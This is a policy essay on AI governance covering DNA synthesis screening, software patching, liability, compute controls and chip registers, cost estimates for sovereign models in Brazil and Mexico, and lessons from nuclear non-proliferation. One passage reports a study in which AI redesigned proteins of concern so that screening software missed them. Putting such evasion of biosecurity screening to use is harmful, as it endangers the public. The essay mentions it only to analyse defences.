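Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that controlling which models people build and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of capable developers grows. Such controls also block useful applications, not just harmful ones. To complement controls on developers, they recommend accepting that some capabilities will spread and reducing the resulting damage. Society can make a harmful use harder to carry out, defend against it, or repair the damage afterwards.

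AI companies have adopted part of this idea. OpenAI's June 2026 plan includes a government strategy for biodefence and cybersecurity. Anthropic's framework from the same month has a section on investing in society's ability to withstand biological and other threats, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

DNA screening is a good example because it works no matter who has the AI model. A person who uses AI to design a dangerous virus still needs physical DNA, and laboratories usually order it from specialised companies. Before filling an order, a company can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and investigate the customer if it finds a match.

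AI can also help people get around screening. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern so that their sequences looked different. Screening software missed many of the new versions. After its developers updated it, the software caught about 97% of those most likely to still work. Screeners will need another update whenever design tools improve, and an attacker may need only one sequence to get through.

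Sellers that don't screen are a bigger gap. If nine companies out of ten check their orders, an attacker will go to the tenth, so nearly all of them have to screen. Screening also depends on laboratories buying their DNA from a limited number of suppliers. If cheap desktop machines let laboratories make long sequences themselves, governments would have much the same problem with DNA as they may soon have with chips.

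For software, the main defence is to repair flaws before attackers use them. AI has made part of this much faster. In the August 2025 final of a contest held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs, and repaired 43. Models have improved greatly since then.

Installing software fixes often takes longer than writing them. Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disrupt about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Hospitals have to check that updates don't break medical equipment, and they need money and staff to replace machines that no longer receive updates.

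Liability works more indirectly, by making companies pay for harm they carelessly cause. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants courts to keep the power to hold companies liable even if Congress passes new safety rules. Anthropic (2026) likewise proposes that following federal rules should not by itself protect a developer from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but thinks it cannot ensure safety alone, because it does not give companies strong enough incentives.

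The incentives are weakest for small developers. If a project has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, the expected damage is $10 million. A company worth $100 billion could pay for all the damage, so its expected loss is the full $10 million. A company worth $5 million could lose no more than $5 million, so its expected loss is only $50,000, and an anonymous group might pay nothing.

Courts could instead hold the original developer responsible for what others do with a model it released. Victims would be more likely to receive compensation, but developers might stop publishing weights. If they did, researchers and start-ups in poorer countries, who can run an open-weight model on a few rented chips, would lose some of the access they have now.

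The time available for all these defences depends on how quickly a capability spreads. In the earlier example, a university with a hundredth of a company's budget needed about 2.6 years to match the company's model. That may be long enough to update screening software many times, but not to replace the computers in every hospital. If the company releases the model's weights, defenders have only the time the company gave them before the release.

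## Can access be widened without giving up oversight?

Governments can widen access to compute by letting more people own chips or rent time on chips that a few large companies own. Barnett recommends that governments restrict small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and promote cloud services instead, so that the hardware stays in large data centres that regulators can find. Some critics of compute controls reply that the shortage of compute is the main harm. Others worry about how much power the companies renting out the chips would have.

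### Keeping the option to stop

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett proposes policies that would let governments halt AI development later if they decide they must, but would not themselves halt it. To halt it, governments would ban training above a compute threshold, move all large clusters into monitored data centres, restrict research that weakens the threshold, and let rival countries verify all of this. People could keep running existing models as long as none was catastrophically dangerous.

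Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make such a plan unworkable and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He calls better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse, and losing track of existing chips only "difficult", although he also writes that a wide spread of hardware might be effectively irreversible. The milder rating is easier to defend, because chips wear out and need electricity. A government can also order owners to register their chips or offer to buy them back, but it cannot make researchers forget a better training method.

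His stronger point is that the number of untracked chips matters more than their share. If the world has 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and regulators lose track of 1%, the equivalent of 500,000 H100s will be missing. About 38,000 H100s can complete a training run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so the missing chips could supply thirteen such runs at once.

Barnett also argues that governments should act early, because nobody knows how far hardware can spread before a halt becomes impossible, and governments may find out only afterwards. This uncertainty is a good reason to start a chip register now, since a register costs little and is much harder to compile later. It is a weaker reason to refuse sales, because it also leaves unclear how many refusals would be enough, and the buyers refused lose out immediately. Barnett calls the costs of his policies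 relatively small but does not estimate what small buyers would lose.

Barnett says the measures he recommends are less useful to governments willing to accept considerably less certainty. A government has to account for nearly every large cluster if it wants to be sure nobody is training a dangerous model, but it can tolerate many more cluster owners if it mainly wants incident reports and lawsuits against careless companies.

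### When shortage is the harm

Frazier (2025), in *How Applying Abundance Thinking to AI Could Help Humanity Flourish*, makes the opposite case with a hypothetical scenario. In it, China blockades Taiwan in 2028, a cyberattack stops ASML's production, and the United States responds with $750 billion for chipmaking. Five agencies must all approve each project, so by 2031 the programme has allocated only $50 billion. The big AI companies keep operating with the chips they already have, while a university project that forecasts severe storms closes before a destructive hurricane season.

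Frazier borrows the idea of "abundance" from a book by Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, who blame many American shortages on procedures that no longer serve their purpose. He proposes public compute as national infrastructure, like the interstate highways, and zones where developers could quickly get permits for data centres and the power plants to supply them.

These proposals are partly compatible with Barnett's. A public cluster is large, has a known owner and stays in one place, so a regulator can monitor it. Frazier's test for procedures would also allow some oversight. An ownership check on a $6.5 million rental could pass that test because it serves a purpose at a modest cost, while the same check on a $2,000 research project probably could not.

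The essay is weaker on misuse. Frazier rejects "false choices between innovation and safeguards", but he doesn't consider what happens if someone uses the new compute to do harm. He also wants the benefits to reach "all Americans", which wouldn't help a researcher in Argentina. In the happier version of his story, the storm project gets priority access to compute, so even a government committed to abundance would decide who gets compute first.

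### Power in the hands of a few owners

*Computational Power and AI*, a report by Vipra and Myers West for the AI Now Institute, describes how scarcity strengthens the companies that own compute. A start-up that builds its own models usually needs credits or a contract from a large cloud provider, and the provider has good reasons to make it hard for the start-up to leave. When demand exceeds supply, the provider also chooses whom to serve. Microsoft was reportedly rationing access to its hardware in 2023.

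Following Barnett's advice would bring these companies more customers, and the November export rule already favours the American ones by exempting them from its new licence requirement. Sastry and colleagues support compute governance but concede that it can strengthen the powerful and entrench authoritarian governments. They also warn that giving several parties a veto over large training runs could give each of them enormous power.

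Vipra and Myers West mention a possible remedy: forbidding companies that control essential infrastructure from discriminating between customers. In cloud computing, such a law could require providers to serve anyone who passed their identity checks, charge published prices, and refuse customers only for reasons set out in advance. Regulators would still have just a few large sites to watch, but the owners would have less freedom to favour their partners. But the law would not bind foreign governments. If the US government ordered an American provider to drop its Brazilian customers, Brazil's competition authority could do little to stop it.

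### A home-grown model for Brazil or Mexico

How much access and oversight conflict depends partly on how much compute a country needs. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) estimates this for Brazil and Mexico, assuming a model good enough for schools, courts, public offices and local languages but not one that could compete at the frontier. It uses DeepSeek V3 as the benchmark and sets the training compute at 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

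Malagon and colleagues compared two chips, the H100 and the older A100, and two training periods, 90 and 150 days. They assumed that the chips would reach 55.2% of their peak speed and that H100s would train with 8-bit numbers, at a peak of 2,000 trillion operations per second:

chips = 3 × 10^24 ÷ (seconds × peak operations per second × 0.552)

The study's text gives about 350 H100s for the 150-day run, but its formula gives 210 for 150 days and 350 for 90 days. The table uses the formula's results. The last column compares each cluster's total processing performance (TPP) with the 12,000,000 TPP that a data centre may supply to Chinese companies without a licence.

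| Cluster | Chips | Cost in the study | Share of the 12,000,000 TPP limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 90 days | 350 | $13.9 million | 46% |
| H100, 150 days | 210 | $8.4 million | 28% |
| A100, 90 days | 2,240 | $32.6 million | 93% |
| A100, 150 days | 1,340 | $19.7 million | 56% |

The training run is less than a third of the European Union's 10^25 FLOP threshold and 3% of California's. The TPP limit doesn't restrict Brazil's own training, but it indicates how much compute the US government considers worth controlling.

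The cost estimates are probably too low. They cover only hardware and electricity, not staff, data or failed experiments. The Brazilian totals are almost identical to the Mexican ones, although the study reports a 16% import duty in Brazil and none in Mexico. At the study's own prices, 350 H100s with supporting equipment would cost $15.0 million in Mexico and $17.4 million in Brazil.

The chip count is also optimistic. With 16-bit numbers and 40% of peak speed, as assumed earlier for the TPP limit, the 90-day run needs about 970 H100s. Those chips would cost about $42 million in Mexico and exceed the TPP limit by more than a quarter. Brazil or Mexico could still afford them under the study's spending ceiling of $52 million, but the cluster would no longer be well below the level that concerns the US government.

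A developer willing to train for longer needs fewer chips. On the study's assumptions, 86 H100s could finish the run in a year. Malagon and colleagues therefore recommend longer training to countries short of chips. Longer training would work equally well for someone trying to stay below a limit on cluster size, but not for someone trying to stay below a limit on total FLOP.

Malagon and colleagues concluded that export controls were not the obstacle, based on the AI Diffusion Rule's national quota of 790 million TPP. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates that quota to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, so the 350 H100s would have used less than 1% of it. But the United States never enforced the rule, and Brazilian buyers have needed an American licence for advanced AI chips since 19 November 2026. The new requirement covers five countries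 but not Mexico, so the same project now faces different rules in the study's two countries.

Queiroz (2026) reports in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* that Brazil's government wants to spend about 1 billion reais on a larger project, a public supercomputer. It may need thousands of advanced chips and, depending on their type, an American licence. Queiroz also notes that the rule names no Brazilian company that has diverted chips and presents no specific evidence of diversion in Brazil.

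### How long the margin lasts

The compute in the Brazil and Mexico study is below the legal thresholds today, but better algorithms will let the same cluster produce stronger models. The table shows how soon a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP could match one that takes 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP now.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Matches today's 10^25 run | Matches today's 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 13 months | 38 months |
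| 6-fold | 8 months | 23 months |
| 16-fold | 5 months | 15 months |

These times may be too short, because some new methods help small runs less than large ones. But a cluster usually lasts several years, so Brazil could buy one for a harmless purpose and later be able to train a model that regulators would want to inspect.

The same progress also reduces the compute Brazil needs. At the sixfold rate, 58 H100s could train the study's model a year from now. If the capability a country needs and the capability considered dangerous both stay fixed, the compute required for each falls at the same rate. A regulator could then, in principle, keep lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters without stopping anyone from building the model they originally wanted.

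In practice the margin would still shrink. Owners will not hand back five-sixths of their chips each year. Users will also compare their national chatbot with the best one available, so a model that seemed good enough in 2025 may not satisfy them in 2028. If a country aims to stay within a certain distance of the frontier, the compute it needs will grow as leading developers spend more.

Many uses do not require training a model from scratch. In the earlier distillation example, eight H100s could retrain an existing model in six days with about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, one two-thousandth of the study's total. That is probably enough for a health ministry that wants a chatbot in Portuguese, because it can start from an open-weight model. A government that wants to choose all the training data, or to avoid relying on a Chinese or American developer, would need more compute.

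### Who could cut the access off?

Several arrangements would let more people use compute while someone continued to monitor it. They differ in who could withdraw access.

| Arrangement | Who gains access | Who can cut it off | What stays unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting in monitored data centres | Researchers, companies and public bodies that can pay | The provider and its government | Independence from foreign companies and states |
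| Chips in return for safeguards | Governments and companies that accept inspection | The exporting country, for new chips and repairs | Help for countries that cannot afford chips |
| Public compute with conditions | People whose projects the programme approves | The government that pays for it | Access for people in countries without a programme |
| Shared international facility | Researchers from member countries | The host country, or the members by vote | National control over priorities |
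| Models run by their developer | Anyone with an internet connection and an eligible account | The developer and its government | The ability to inspect or build models |
| Open-weight models | Anyone with enough chips | Nobody, once people have downloaded them | Control over how the developer trained the model |

At Runpod's October price, renting 350 H100s for a 90-day project would cost about $3 million, a fifth of what the study's prices imply for buying them. Buying would pay off only after about 15 months of constant use, even without counting electricity. The main reason to own a cluster is therefore control.

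The new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies show why control matters. BIS made them public on 16 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, and they took effect three days later, with a 90-day grace period for existing rentals. Other countries that depend on rented American chips can also see how quickly the terms may change. A treaty could require longer notice and an independent appeal, but this would slow the response to a real emergency.

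The United States has tried offering chips in return for safeguards. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a country could have doubled its quota to about 100,000 GPUs by making certain commitments to the US government. Four months after issuing the rule, the government announced that it would abandon it, so a country that had changed its laws to qualify would have gained nothing.

The conditions BIS set in January 2026 for selling certain chips to China go beyond customer screening. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an exporter must also list remote customers in certain countries, and the chips' combined total processing performance (TPP) must not exceed half of what goes to American customers for use in the United States. According to the Federal Register, BIS reviews even applications that meet every condition case by case, so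 buyers have no guarantee of supply.

A better offer would guarantee a licence to any country that accepted random audits, location checks and a limit on cluster size. Suppose 100 countries each bought 350 H100s on these terms. The hardware would cost about $1.5 billion before import duties and make up 0.07% of the world's expected stock at the end of 2026. Inspecting 100 known sites would be far easier than tracing tens of thousands of private owners. Inspections would have to continue, because at the sixfold rate each site could match one of today's 10^26 FLOP runs within two years.

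Public compute can give overseers more information than a commercial cloud does, because a public programme can ask applicants to describe their work. It can also limit each project's compute and require tests before anyone releases a model. But reviewers may favour established universities or reject research that criticises the government, so the rules for choosing projects matter as much as the number of chips.

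A shared international facility would spread the cost and give smaller countries a vote, but its members could still exclude people. CERN, the physics laboratory that European countries run near Geneva, ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine. Splitting an AI facility across several countries would prevent any one host from closing all of it, though inspectors would have more sites to check.

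Offering models instead of chips reaches the most people for the least money, and the developer can suspend the account of anyone who misuses the models. Of all the arrangements in the table, releasing weights gives users the most secure access and overseers the least control.

### The nuclear bargain

Countries have tried trading technology for inspection before. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which nuclear powers would share civilian technology and an international agency would supervise it. The United States and other suppliers later helped many countries build research reactors and train scientists. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957.

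The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned this into a general bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed the members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

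In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably one reason, along with military alliances, pressure from the superpowers and the cost of building a bomb.

Nuclear oversight has sometimes failed. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian reactor with American heavy water, after promising to use them peacefully. Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. For compute, these cases suggest that inspectors need the right to look for undeclared clusters, and that suppliers must plan for a country that takes the chips and then leaves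 the agreement.

Brazil's history shows what can happen when a supplier changes the terms. After India's nuclear test, the United States tightened its conditions, and a 1978 law required inspections of all a customer's nuclear sites, even under existing agreements. Brazil refused, and it secretly developed uranium enrichment, partly because it distrusted foreign suppliers. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina created a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's sites, and Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1998. Neighbouring countries could audit each other's AI clusters in the same way, which some governments might accept more readily than American inspections.

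Nuclear material is much easier to govern than compute in two important respects. First, the IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb, and that figure has barely needed to change because the physics stays the same. If the amount fell sixfold a year, as the compute needed for a given AI capability may do, it would be about 220 grams after two years, and inspectors would have to keep searching for smaller quantities. Second, no one can copy plutonium, whereas a single undetected training run could produce a model that spreads around the world.

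Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear power. A power reactor cannot explode like a bomb, and a country needs other facilities to turn the reactor's fuel into weapons material. But the same chips can train a medical assistant and a hacking tool, and one model may serve as both.

The nuclear treaty has lasted for more than half a century despite complaints that it is unfair. Countries without weapons must open their nuclear sites to inspectors, while the five recognised nuclear powers have kept their arsenals and decide which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection. A compute agreement would probably draw the same complaint. About 72% of recent AI compute is in the United States. If inspectors could enter a 350-chip cluster in São Paulo but not an American company's data centre with a thousand times as many chips, Brazil would have good reason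 to call the agreement unfair.
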